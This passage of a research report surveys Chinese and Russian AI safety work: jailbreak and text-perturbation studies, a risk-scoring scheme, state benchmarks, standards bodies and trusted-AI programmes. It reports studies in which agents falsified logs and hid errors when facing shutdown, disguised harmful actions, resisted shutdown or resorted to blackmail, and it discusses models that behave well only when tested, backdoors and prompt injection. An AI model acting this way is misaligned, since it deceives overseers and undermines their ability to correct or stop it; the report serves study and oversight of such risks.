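The right-hand column needs more caution. Inserted characters changed 27.5% of the answers but raised the error rate by only 1.4 percentage points (the article's text says that every attack added at least two). Many of the changes must therefore have been from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another. The article doesn't report how often ChatGPT changed its answer when asked the same unaltered question twice, so we can't tell how much of the 27.5% was due to ordinary randomness.

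The team also found, incidentally, that ChatGPT sometimes answered correctly even when the accompanying passage was completely garbled, and they suspected that it had memorised the dataset. They proposed a "relative training index" to detect this. For each question, software damages a growing share of the words, in steps of 10%, until the model's answer changes. The index is the average share at which this happens across the dataset, so a high value suggests memorisation.

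It could also mean that the questions are easy to answer without the passage. Ye and colleagues describe the index as a relative measure, and it can support little more than that. Still, the underlying worry is serious for anyone who uses public test questions to judge a model.

When this article appeared in July 2025, its models were badly out of date: the version of ChatGPT was GPT-3.5. An English preprint with nearly the same abstract, *Assessing Hidden Risks of LLMs*, had been on arXiv since May 2023, and the datasets are also in English. Foreign readers therefore miss very little by not reading the Chinese article, but the study of Chinese text in the *Journal of Software* has no obvious English substitute.

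Chinese-language journals also publish original research on jailbreaks. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) at the People's Public Security University report in *Research on Large Model Security Assessment Technology* that a new attack had an average success rate above 80% on eight mainstream models.

### A risk score for 523 incidents

Some original work in these journals is not experimental. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scheme to help regulators decide which risks to prioritize. Their paper, *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, appeared in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's policy journal. Most of the authors, including Fang Binxing, are at Guangzhou University, and one is at the University of Palermo.

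The scheme divides risks into two groups by what triggers them. Some, such as hallucination and bias, arise inside the model without an attacker. Others, such as jailbreaks, require someone to attack or misuse the model. The Chinese names for both groups contain 安全, but the English abstract calls one "internal safety" and the other "application security".

To fill in the scheme, the researchers collected incidents from 2021 to 2024. Six language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, independently described each incident on a standard form, and software compared the descriptions. Where the descriptions differed too much, three human experts reviewed the case. This left 523 usable incidents of 28 types, of which 255 were internal and 268 involved an attacker. The United States accounted for 210 incidents and China for 143.

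In a trial on 100 cases, agreement between labels rose from 0.74 with human labelling alone to 0.89 with the combined method, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The labels could still be wrong, because the experts reviewed only cases where the six models differed and would not have seen a mistake that all six shared.

The grading adapts DREAD, an established checklist from computer security. Experts score a risk from 1 to 9 on damage (D), reproducibility (R), exploitability (E), affected users (A) and discoverability (V here, to keep it apart from damage). The original checklist weights all five equally. Jia and colleagues had experts compare the items in pairs to set new weights, and combined the scores into two numbers:

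$$\text{impact} = 0.6D + 0.4A, \qquad \text{likelihood} = 0.4R + 0.4E + 0.2V.$$

A table then converts the impact and likelihood scores into a high, medium or low risk rating. The worked example is an AI search engine that answered 500 questions about common prescription drugs. Only 54% of its answers matched the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22% could lead to serious harm or death. The scores were 9 for damage, 7 for reproducibility, 8 for exploitability, 9 for affected users and 6 for discoverability. Impact is 9 and likelihood is 2.8 + 3.2 + 1.2 = 7.2, which makes the risk high.

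For jailbreaks, exploitability and reproducibility are high almost by default because anyone can copy a prompt, so the grade depends mainly on the damage.

Discoverability is the weak part of the scheme. In the formula, a risk that is harder to notice gets a lower likelihood score. If the drug errors had scored 1 for discoverability instead of 6, their likelihood would have dropped from 7.2 to 6.2. But in discussing data theft and tampering with training data, Jia and colleagues treat attacks as more serious when they are harder to notice. A regulator who applied the formula mechanically could rank hidden backdoors too low. Still, the paper gives the weights and the example in full, so other researchers can find and fix such problems.

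### How much comes from English research

The reference lists give a lot of support to the sceptical view that these journals mainly repackage English papers for readers who prefer Chinese. The introduction to the 2024 special topic, which is also a short survey of the field, has 79 references, and the first 57 are all in English. Of the first 36 references in Jia and colleagues, 35 are in English. The exception is a Chinese government regulation, which also appears in the list under an English title. In total, 92 of these 93 references are in English, and none is a Chinese-language research paper.

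Two lists are a small sample, but the search method Jia and colleagues describe explains the result. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and arXiv with English keywords and focused on highly cited papers from big international AI conferences. Of the 219 works they selected, 121 were conference papers. They do not mention searching CNKI or Wanfang. A Chinese-language article would have had little chance of being included, even though Chinese researchers published the framework in Chinese.

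Some of the references in English are to Chinese work. The 57 include the JADE paper from Fudan and SafetyBench, a set of safety questions from Tsinghua University. Chinese researchers publish in English, and other Chinese researchers cite and summarise their papers in Chinese. The defences that Guo and colleagues explain also come mostly from papers in English, by authors in several countries.

The sceptic is largely right about the surveys, and their value depends on how well and how quickly they summarise the research. Publication times vary widely. Guo and colleagues submitted their survey in February 2025, and it was published by June. Jiang and colleagues waited 16 months, from April 2024 to August 2025, although they revised the text during that time. New attacks appear every month, so a survey that takes that long is more useful as a textbook than as a guide to current threats.

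Among the original papers, the tests of nine ways of altering Chinese text produced results that companies with Chinese customers need, and few English-language teams would have run them. The 143 Chinese incidents in the risk study may also be useful abroad, because English-language records of AI accidents probably miss some of them. Neither contribution would rank among the field's most important discoveries, which fits the prediction that Chinese researchers send their strongest general results to English-language venues. But it was too simple to predict that Chinese journals would publish little except surveys and applied engineering.

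### Alignment and loss of control

Almost all of these papers mention alignment, usually as a barrier that an attacker gets around. Li Nan and colleagues, for instance, describe jailbreaks as weakening the effect of alignment. Far fewer discuss whether alignment might fail without an attacker, or whether people could lose control of an AI system and be unable to steer or stop it.

The fullest discussion is in the introduction to the 2024 special topic. It covers goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but produces unintended behaviour in new situations, and reward misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong behaviour by mistake. It ends with "Hinton's question", named after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who doubts that a less intelligent species can control a more intelligent one. The introduction describes this as an urgent problem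 that needs both theory and new techniques, but none of the 12 papers in the collection is about it.

Later surveys cover loss of control even less. Guo and colleagues don't include it among their seven risks, and Jiang and colleagues leave it out of their risk diagram, where the "safety" category covers harmful content, malicious use and wasted resources.

Jia and colleagues deliberately exclude catastrophic risks, arguing that these combine very low probability with extreme impact and deep uncertainty, and need separate assessment by specialists. The top score of 9 therefore stands for the worst outcome that is still foreseeable and manageable. They justify this by saying that current models run in controlled settings and behave predictably, a strong assumption given that much of the article describes unpredictable failures. Because of the exclusion, a regulator can't use the scheme to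 compare loss of control with, say, bad medical advice. The researchers cite *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* and a taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI, which both deal with extreme risks, but only as examples of work on the technical causes of risk.

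## Chinese institutes and the demands of the state

University groups write most of China's AI safety research, while a few state bodies decide what AI companies have to test for. The same people often work on both sides. The director of a state-backed laboratory chairs the national working group on AI safety standards, and categories from official rules reappear in academic papers. This partly explains why authors in Chinese journals write much more about forbidden output than about loss of control.

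### University groups and the count of their papers

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, counts Chinese papers on frontier AI safety, which concerns severe risks from the most capable general models. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from six a month in the seven months before that. Concordia counted around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

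These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the early ones are averages and the later ones are single months, which a conference deadline can inflate. Concordia AI's database held more than 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025, according to its newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The 2024 averages account for about 130 of those papers in the first 13 months, which leaves roughly 30 a month for the other 19. June 2025 was therefore a fairly normal month, and the growth since early 2024 is too large to be explained by timing.

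The database includes papers and preprints that have a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and deal with a large model or an AI model for scientific research. Concordia leaves out much of what English speakers call AI security, such as the protection of data and model weights, but it includes robustness to adversarial attack, so a paper on jailbreaking a large language model qualifies. It acknowledges that focusing on frontier models excludes many safety papers about smaller ones. Chinese journals also publish articles on backdoors in image classifiers, which the database would exclude regardless of language.

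Concordia's summary of its method doesn't specify which languages it covers and doesn't mention CNKI or Wanfang. The technical papers named in its newsletters have English titles. The counts therefore probably cover English-language papers, perhaps with a few Chinese-language articles, and can't show whether research in Chinese-language journals is growing at the same pace.

Concordia counts a research group as leading if one of its researchers is among the last two or three people listed on at least three frontier safety papers, since those people usually guided the work. In spring 2024, 11 groups qualified, mostly at universities and mostly in Beijing and Shanghai. They included teams at Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, along with Shanghai AI Laboratory, Microsoft Research Asia and the technology company ByteDance. Eight of the 11 had a senior safety researcher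 who had won or been nominated for a major conference award, or who ranked among the most cited 2% of scientists in their field. Those honours recognise past work on any subject, so they are weak evidence about the safety papers. Alignment was the most common topic, and few papers were about how frontier models work internally.

Concordia AI released a 2026 edition of the report on 14 July, with an interactive website, according to the archive of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The papers Concordia selected in spring 2026 came from a wider set of universities, including Zhejiang, Tianjin and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. One of them, on jailbreak defence, came from the military's National University of Defense Technology.

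Many of these newer papers are about agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state telecoms company China Mobile gave ten models tasks they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time. One trigger was the prospect of shutdown, which led agents to falsify logs and hide errors. Better reasoning didn't reduce the misbehaviour, but changed it from strategic deception to open rule-breaking with a stated justification.

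A Fudan University team developed software for agent test environments that runs the files, databases and tools as real code and leaves only dialogue and other changeable content to a language model. People can't build many environments by hand, and if a language model improvises a whole environment, its files and databases may contradict each other halfway through a test. In the team's trials, weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate ones.

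Most of the surveys in Chinese journals do not discuss models that work against their users when no attacker is involved. Researchers at Chinese universities actively study this subject, but they write about it in English.

### Laboratories with state backing

Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the clearest example of a state-backed institution working on severe risks. One of its test sets, SALAD-Bench, has more than 200 questions on topics such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Another, FLAMES, covers both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. In 2025 the laboratory and Concordia published a set of evaluation results and a framework for monitoring and managing frontier risks, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports.

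The laboratory also builds defences such as AgentDoG, a system that monitors agents. It flags unsafe behaviour and is designed to identify where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. This is more useful to an engineer than a warning alone, because a malicious web page and a badly designed tool require different fixes. The laboratory released the monitoring models in three sizes, along with a test set of 500 agent interactions checked by people.

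Researchers from the laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, they thought existing tests were too easy and artificial, so theirs includes several machines, uncertain targets and real defences. The seven models they tested in 2025 completed some simple tasks, but none got past the defences. Such results date quickly, and in August 2026 Concordia AI announced that the indices on its risk-monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

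Zeng Yi works at the Academy's Institute of Automation and also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). Beijing-AISI does for the city roughly what a national AI safety institute does for a country, and it appears to test Chinese models. In early 2026 it produced a security audit tool for OpenClaw, an agent that had spread rapidly in China.

Other researchers at the Institute of Automation helped write Yang, Cheng and colleagues' *M3-SafetyBench*, a Chinese-language manuscript for *Scientia Sinica Informationis*. It proposes a safety test for Chinese language models in general use and in education, with one part for "content safety" and another for "functional safety". The authors say existing tests often cover only one kind of attack or a narrow range of tasks. "Content safety" is a standard category in Chinese regulation, and making it a top-level category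 in the test makes the results easy for a Chinese company to use. The authors' funders include two public science foundations and a research fund connected with Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that several other countries have set up since 2023. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

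In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) concluded that the association's main job was to represent China abroad. They found few signs that it would test models itself. It seemed to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. Its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was apparently only in English. The British institute, by contrast, began with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order.

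With a network, the government doesn't have to choose one institution over its rivals. The network also gives scientists who worry about catastrophic risks an official platform. Singer and colleagues think that the scientists' concern is genuine, but that the state gives its backing mostly because it wants to take part in international discussions.

Their description dates from June 2025. A month later, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the association hosted the first session on AI safety in the main programme of Shanghai's World AI Conference. Hosting a session is still the work of a representative. Several of the association's members do test models, and a foreign researcher who wants results should go to them.

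Most additions in 2026 were new units and projects inside existing organisations. The national standards committee set up an AI safety working group in March, a research centre under the industry ministry began building another benchmark, or standard test, in July, and ByteDance had a new safety department by October.

### What a chatbot has to pass

Chinese AI policy ranges from binding regulations to voluntary standards, as Ng, a Concordia staff member, explains in the talk *AI Policy in China*. The binding 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to assess the safety of the generative AI services they offer to the public. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets out the details. It published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* in February 2024, and a national standard replaced that document in 2025.

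The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five categories:

- content that violates "core socialist values" (8 risks), from subversion and separatism to terrorism, pornography and false information,
- discrimination (9),
- commercial offences such as breaches of intellectual property (5),
- violations of other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy (7),
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information (2).

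A company then has to keep three banks of test questions and draw random samples from them.

| Questions | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test of output | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The limit on unnecessary refusals is sensible, because without it a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse anything that sounds risky. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't block those subjects entirely.

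The pass marks still allow a model to give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions. With a sample of 300, a model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse has about a one-in-ten chance of scoring 95% or better by luck, and a company that fails can try again. More seriously, a model can do well on plain questions and badly when someone is trying to trick it, so a good score on a fixed question bank is little evidence of resistance to jailbreaks.

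The 31 risks do not include loss of control. Under the document's general provisions, companies should watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making malware or biological and chemical weapons, but the provisions set no test or pass mark for any of these.

Rules like these create steady demand for Chinese question sets, classifiers and filters, which helps to explain why researchers produce so many. The industry ministry's research centre wants its new benchmark to cover 31 risks in five categories, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). These numbers match TC260's list, so the centre has very likely adopted it. The centre also plans to add automated stress tests and checks for jailbreaks.

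The state has also begun to regulate the research itself. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies told universities, institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees that review projects before they start. Outside experts must also review some high-risk projects. Concordia AI expects the effect to depend on details that CAICT and another standards institute are still writing. A team that wants to develop a new attack could find the review a nuisance or only a formality.

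### TC260's frameworks and its work on agents

TC260 has also published three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework, each in September. The 2024 version already included frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. Version 2.0, published in 2025, added a five-level risk scale, from low to "extremely serious". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the level depends on how intelligent the system is and on where and how widely people use it. Version 3.0 came out in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

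The frameworks are not law, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats version 2.0 as a guide to official thinking and a possible preview of technical standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator, guided the project. Geopolitechs argues in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that the Administration keeps its influence through these yearly updates while avoiding new binding laws. That was a fair description in 2025, but in April 2026 the Administration and four other agencies issued a binding regulation on AI companions, including a ban on virtual partners for minors.

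Standards take longer to produce than frameworks. In January 2025, TC260 published a plan for the standards that would put the first framework into practice. By April 2026 it still had no such plan for version 2.0, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. A company can therefore read about a risk in an official framework well before anyone tells it what to measure.

The AI safety working group that TC260 created on 20 March 2026 may speed this up. Previously, a group that also handled quantum computing and other new technologies was responsible for this work. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the new group. The four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response team, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre that tests information technology security. At the first meeting, Zhou called for the group to anticipate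 frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. The group's priorities for 2026 are more immediate and include agents, safety filters, data protection and human-like chatbots.

Agents became a higher priority because of OpenClaw. In March the emergency response team warned that indirect prompt injection could make OpenClaw leak data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a title that drew more than a million views on one social network. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the software.

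TC260 then published a 90-page report on agent safety, which Concordia AI summarises. The report divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and describes 11 threats and the countermeasures for each. Most of the threats are practical problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to the next. But the countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to step in, which would also help against an agent that pursued the wrong goal by itself. TC260 proposes eight new standards and wants six of them within a year or two, probably beginning with a general security framework for agents.

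### CAICT's tests

CAICT publishes more test results than most Chinese state bodies. These results are especially valuable because companies disclose so little. Nine leading developers published safety test results for only 3.6% of their models, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 with an industry alliance and more than 30 organisations. The benchmark has over a million test items and uses more than 20 kinds of attack, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("Research report on AI safety governance").

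In July 2025 CAICT tested 15 open-weight models that write code. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. CAICT builds its coding test cases from fragments of real open-source projects and combines them with attacks meant to make a model follow malicious instructions. The coding set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. Models have to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code.

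CAICT rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. Testers without expert knowledge who asked for attack code got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes. Models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced attacks, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose. Models also made errors when explaining code, but these had less potential for misuse.

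These results are poor, and CAICT deserves credit for publishing them, but they are harder to use than they should be. CAICT withholds the names of most of the models behind individual results, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) points out, so a company choosing between them can't tell which two to avoid. All 15 models are Chinese, so the test doesn't show whether they are worse than foreign ones, and they are now old.

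CAICT reported some other results in 2025:

- All 15 language models in a separate test invented facts in more than 10% of their output. For models that also handle pictures, the rate was above 30%.
- One Chinese reasoning model produced harmful output three times as often when testers tried to lead it astray.
- In a joint test with Ant Group, 6% of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote before its answers touched on "sensitive" categories.

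The R1 result matters for any kind of content, because a filter that checks only the final answer will miss the reasoning the model wrote before it, which users can often read. CAICT called this a new type of content security risk.

In 2025 Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, because the updates he had seen dealt mostly with hallucination. He corrected himself after finding the detailed coding tests. The published results were still narrower than the 2024 plan, which included questions on whether a model seeks power.

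CAICT widened the plan again in February 2026 with version 2.0 of the benchmark, which adds specific industries, agents and frontier risks, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The first results of the year covered agents on phones and other devices, which rarely produced harmful text but often failed to refuse malicious tasks. A further round in June and July was open to companies that registered, with certificates for participants. According to Concordia AI, the tests CAICT had announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new plan.

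CAICT also organises voluntary AI safety commitments. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed them and 18 had described what they were doing, giving 43 examples in total. The companies wrote these descriptions themselves, and CAICT suggests using outside tests to check that such disclosures are true.

### Political control and severe risks

A sceptic could call much of this "safety" work censorship. Singer and colleagues write that the assessments in the 2023 regulation focused mainly on politically sensitive content. In its 2025 safety report, CAICT observed that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. Concordia found the same emphasis in the industry associations, whose new safety projects in 2024 dealt mostly with content and data.

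CAICT's priorities are similar. It ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rates loss of control "medium-low" because the low likelihood in the near term outweighs the very high severity. This still gives the risk more weight than the scheme for regulators by Jia and colleagues, which excludes catastrophic risks altogether. But a ranking like CAICT's can lead a government to start preparing too late, since the likelihood and maturity scores will rise only as the danger gets close. CAICT partly allows for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

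The case against the sceptic has since become stronger. CAICT, which had ranked loss of control so low, added it to its benchmark three months later. The Cyberspace Administration's rules are responsible for most of the political testing, but the agency also drew attention to loss of control and AI's biological risks in September 2026, according to the title of a Concordia AI briefing. A leading frontier safety laboratory now chairs the group that will write the standards.

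Chinese officials also know of research abroad. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that people from the industry and police ministries helped write CAICT's governance report. The report cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in seven of 100 runs, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. It recommends defences from the same literature, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and misleading it about whether it is in a test. Some Chinese work also reaches the officials through English. The report's figure for contamination in the Chinese vocabulary of OpenAI's models, 46.6%, comes from a Tsinghua-led paper with an English title.

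Concern hasn't yet produced many obligations. TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies barely mention frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as mostly seeing AI as powerful but governable. Scepticism is therefore justified about what a company has to prove before it offers a chatbot to the public, but much less so about what the laboratories study and what the standards bodies now plan. The best evidence of a real change would be a full set of results from CAICT on deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse for named models.

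The methods for testing whether a chatbot refuses to discuss a banned political subject can also test whether it refuses to give instructions for making a weapon, and many of the filters work for both. A company that has built these tests and filters for the regulator can add new categories with fairly little extra work. But a good score on political questions doesn't show how the chatbot will respond to questions about weapons, which have to be tested separately.

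## Russian institutes and the trusted AI programme

The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISP RAS), in Moscow, is central to Russian work on AI security. It has long built tools that find bugs in ordinary software. Since 2021 it has also hosted the Research Center for Trusted Artificial Intelligence, which publishes papers and supplies security tools. The institute's staff are also drafting the national standard that would require such tools.

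Since February 2024, Russia's national AI strategy has defined "trusted" AI technologies as ones that meet security standards, respect principles such as non-discrimination, and exclude any possibility of harm to people or damage to the interests of society and the state. Padaryan (2025), who heads a laboratory at ISP RAS, quotes this definition in *Безопасная разработка технологий ИИ* ("Secure development of AI technologies"). No useful technology can exclude every possibility of harm, so in practice a technology counts as trusted if it meets the standards and passes the tests.

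### The centre at ISP RAS

The institute won the centre in a competition under a federal AI project that the Ministry of Economic Development oversees. *Кибербезопасность в контексте искусственного интеллекта* ("Cybersecurity in the context of artificial intelligence"), by the institute's director, Avetisyan (2022), lists partners including Moscow State University, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, the private technical university Skoltech, Innopolis University and the security company Kaspersky. The industrial partners supply datasets and try out the centre's software. The institute also then had a long-term contract with Samsung Electronics on making models interpretable, and had done research with Russia's Academy of Cryptography.

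The centre's founding paper is *Trusted artificial intelligence* by Turdakov, Avetisyan and colleagues (2022), with 20 authors from eight institutions. It sets out four lines of work:

- checking the open-source frameworks that developers use to build models, and producing corrected versions,
- building tools to detect and resist adversarial attacks, backdoors and malicious code hidden in models, and to explain what models do,
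- creating benchmarks that measure whether a system deserves trust,
- putting the tools together on a cloud platform.

The first line of research is the closest to the institute's older work. Much of the world's AI runs on two frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, and a bug in either can expose every system built on it. The centre searched both frameworks for bugs using fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see what breaks, and static analysis, which examines code without running it. Turdakov and colleagues report 20 errors in PyTorch and nine in TensorFlow. They fuzzed the code that loads saved models, because developers often download trained models from untrusted sources.

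The centre reported the errors to the frameworks' developers and collected the fixes in its own versions, now called TrustTorch and TrustFlow. By January 2025, according to a lecture by Avetisyan, PyTorch and TensorFlow had accepted more than 80 of its patches. Developers abroad therefore benefit from this work even if they don't read Russian.

Much of the research is in English. In 2022 the centre counted nine papers at top-ranked conferences and seven in leading journals, and by 2025 the combined total was above 70. The founding paper summarises such work in Russian and has an English translation. Its English abstract wrongly places the centre at the Institute for Systems Analysis, which employs two of the authors, and the AIRI institute's page for the paper repeats the mistake.

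Turdakov and colleagues point out that it is easy to build a model that resists every adversarial attack if nobody sets a minimum for accuracy and speed. For example, a classifier that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust because no change to a picture can alter its output. The centre's benchmarks therefore have to measure performance and security together.

Avetisyan also had doubts about attack research, although the institute he headed does it. He wrote that the most studied kind of attacker, who alters a model's inputs, is rarely effective in practice. He wanted more realistic assumptions about attackers and more work on practical tasks such as object detection, since most defences had been designed for image classification.

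### Other institutes and companies

In June 2025 ISP RAS was one of seven winners in the third round of state funding for AI research centres, according to HSE's *AI Research Centre*. The others were Skoltech, Innopolis, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, ITMO University, the Higher School of Economics (HSE) and Moscow State University. Each winner gets about 301 million roubles for 2025 and 375 million for 2026, according to Skoltech (2025), and industrial partners must cover at least 30% of the budget. The state funding is a little over $8 million per centre over the two years at mid-2025 exchange rates, and it covers all of a centre's AI research, not just security.

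Most of the winners have other priorities. ITMO's centre is called "Strong AI in Industry" and expects another 340 million roubles from partners that include Sberbank and the oil company Tatneft. The HSE centre works on making large models cheaper to train and run. HSE also has a project called *TrustAI*, which studies the psychology of how people come to trust advice from chatbots. English-language searches for Russian work on "trust" in AI will return both this psychological research and work on trusted AI.

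Skoltech's work is closer to the subject of this report. One of the founding paper's results is a method, developed by Skoltech researchers, for estimating how likely a model is to fail when an attack comes from a known distribution. In March 2025 Skoltech announced a 108-million-rouble grant for Ivan Tyukin to set up a laboratory for "reliable, adaptable, and trustworthy" AI. The founding paper lists Ivan Oseledets at both Skoltech and AIRI, a Moscow AI research institute.

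Among the companies, Sber develops GigaChat, one of Russia's main language models, so it has a direct interest in defences. Kaspersky sells services that look for hidden malicious functions in models, test how well models resist altered inputs, and check training data. It names the ISP RAS centre as its partner. Unlike the founding paper, Kaspersky also covers attacks on the hardware that runs a model, including attacks that increase power consumption.

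Three other groups are relevant mainly for their articles in Russian journals. Dmitry Namiot's group at Moscow State University writes about attacks on machine learning models and ways to test robustness. Igor Kotenko's group at the St Petersburg Federal Research Center has a background in network security, and the group at St Petersburg Polytechnic also approaches AI from a cybersecurity perspective.

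### AI security as an extension of software security

Padaryan claims in a slide heading that everything is developing just as it did for software without AI. Software engineers learned that firewalls, access checks and antivirus programs were not enough, because large programs always contain errors. They aimed to remove as many vulnerabilities as possible during development and to make the remaining ones hard to exploit. Microsoft introduced a secure development process in 2004, and Russia adopted a national standard for secure development in 2016 and revised it in 2024.

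Avetisyan agrees about the method but says that the traditional tools are of little use for AI, because the most important part of an AI system is in the data, not the code. A code scanner can't detect tampering with the training images. Security therefore has to cover a model's whole life, from the choice of data to daily operation, and each stage needs new tools.

The draft national standard turns this argument into requirements. ISP RAS wrote it for technical committee 362 of the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), Russia's regulator for information protection. Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov (2026) presented the draft in May 2026 in *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ* ("Developing secure software that implements AI technologies"). The draft keeps the processes of the 2024 standard, with changes to some, and adds two.

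| Process | What the draft requires for AI |
|---|---|
| Setting requirements | Separate security requirements for the model, protection against known attacks, continuous monitoring in use |
| Modelling threats | Attention to weaknesses and attack scenarios specific to AI |
| Non-functional testing | Simulated attacks and a check of the model's quality |
| Managing datasets (new) | Protected storage, security analysis of the data, cross-checking of labels |
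| Training (new) | A protected environment, trusted frameworks, set measures of training quality |

The draft covers the model, the filters that limit its behaviour, the search systems connected to it, and agents. This scope is sensible because an attacker can use indirect prompt injection against an application even if its underlying model has no hidden flaws.

Padaryan and his co-authors argue that regulators should demand only what existing technology can check, and complain about legislative proposals without clear criteria. This is a good rule for a standard, because an inspector can verify that a company protected its training server but not that its model is "ethical". The rule also suits ISP RAS, which is helping to create a market for its own products. The presentation lists them as tools for meeting the new requirements. Such overlaps are common in standards work, and at least mean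 that someone has tried out the requirements.

In May 2026 the platform could test models that handle images, tables and video, but its roadmap still listed text classification as unfinished. The institute and the presidential academy RANEPA built a separate system, GRACE-LLM, for large language models. It can test more than 50 models, and it rephrases questions to check whether the answers stay consistent.

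The presenters called the plan to adopt the standard in 2026 "optimistic". FSTEC's official threat catalogue already had five entries on AI, numbers 218 to 222, and Padaryan lists updating and extending them as part of its programme.

A research consortium brings this work together with the state's cryptographers. The National Technology Centre for Digital Cryptography, the Academy of Cryptography and ISP RAS founded it in 2024 with the support of the Ministry of Digital Development. It has four working groups:

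- legal rules, under the security company Positive Technologies,
- testing, under the cryptography centre,
- a register of trusted AI products, under the security company Gazinformservice,
- secure development, under ISP RAS.

Security specialists lead all four, which helps to explain why the programme concentrates on attacks and faulty code.

### Goals, deception and loss of control

A vulnerability in ordinary software lets an attacker make a program do something its owner doesn't want. Secure development depends on developers knowing what the program is supposed to do and writing it down. Developers of a language model can't fully do that. They shape its behaviour through examples and rewards, which can teach it the wrong goal even if the data is clean, the framework is trusted and the server is guarded. A model that behaves well only because it detects a test could also pass the simulated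 attacks.

Some of the tools could still help with deceptive models, which would behave roughly like models with a backdoor. Avetisyan describes a defence that removes neurons that rarely activate, since these may encode the backdoor's trigger. Although it wasn't designed to, this defence might occasionally catch unwanted behaviour that a model had picked up by itself. Filters and monitoring are useful regardless of what caused a harmful output.

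Institute staff think trust covers more than cybersecurity. Padaryan divides it into reliable operation in normal conditions, reliable operation under attack, and ethics, in which he includes bias, privacy and people's tendency to rely too much on AI. None of the three parts covers a system that pursues a goal of its own. Both Padaryan and Avetisyan say that AI must not make the final decision where life or health is at stake.

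Avetisyan's lecture cites a December 2024 poll in which 38% of Russians said they did not trust AI. The most common reasons were malfunctions (28%) and the possibility that AI might escape human control (26%). Avetisyan comments that many of the fears are justified, and quotes the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The research plans for 2025–2027, though, are about protecting models, analysing large ones and passing tools on to fields such as medicine.

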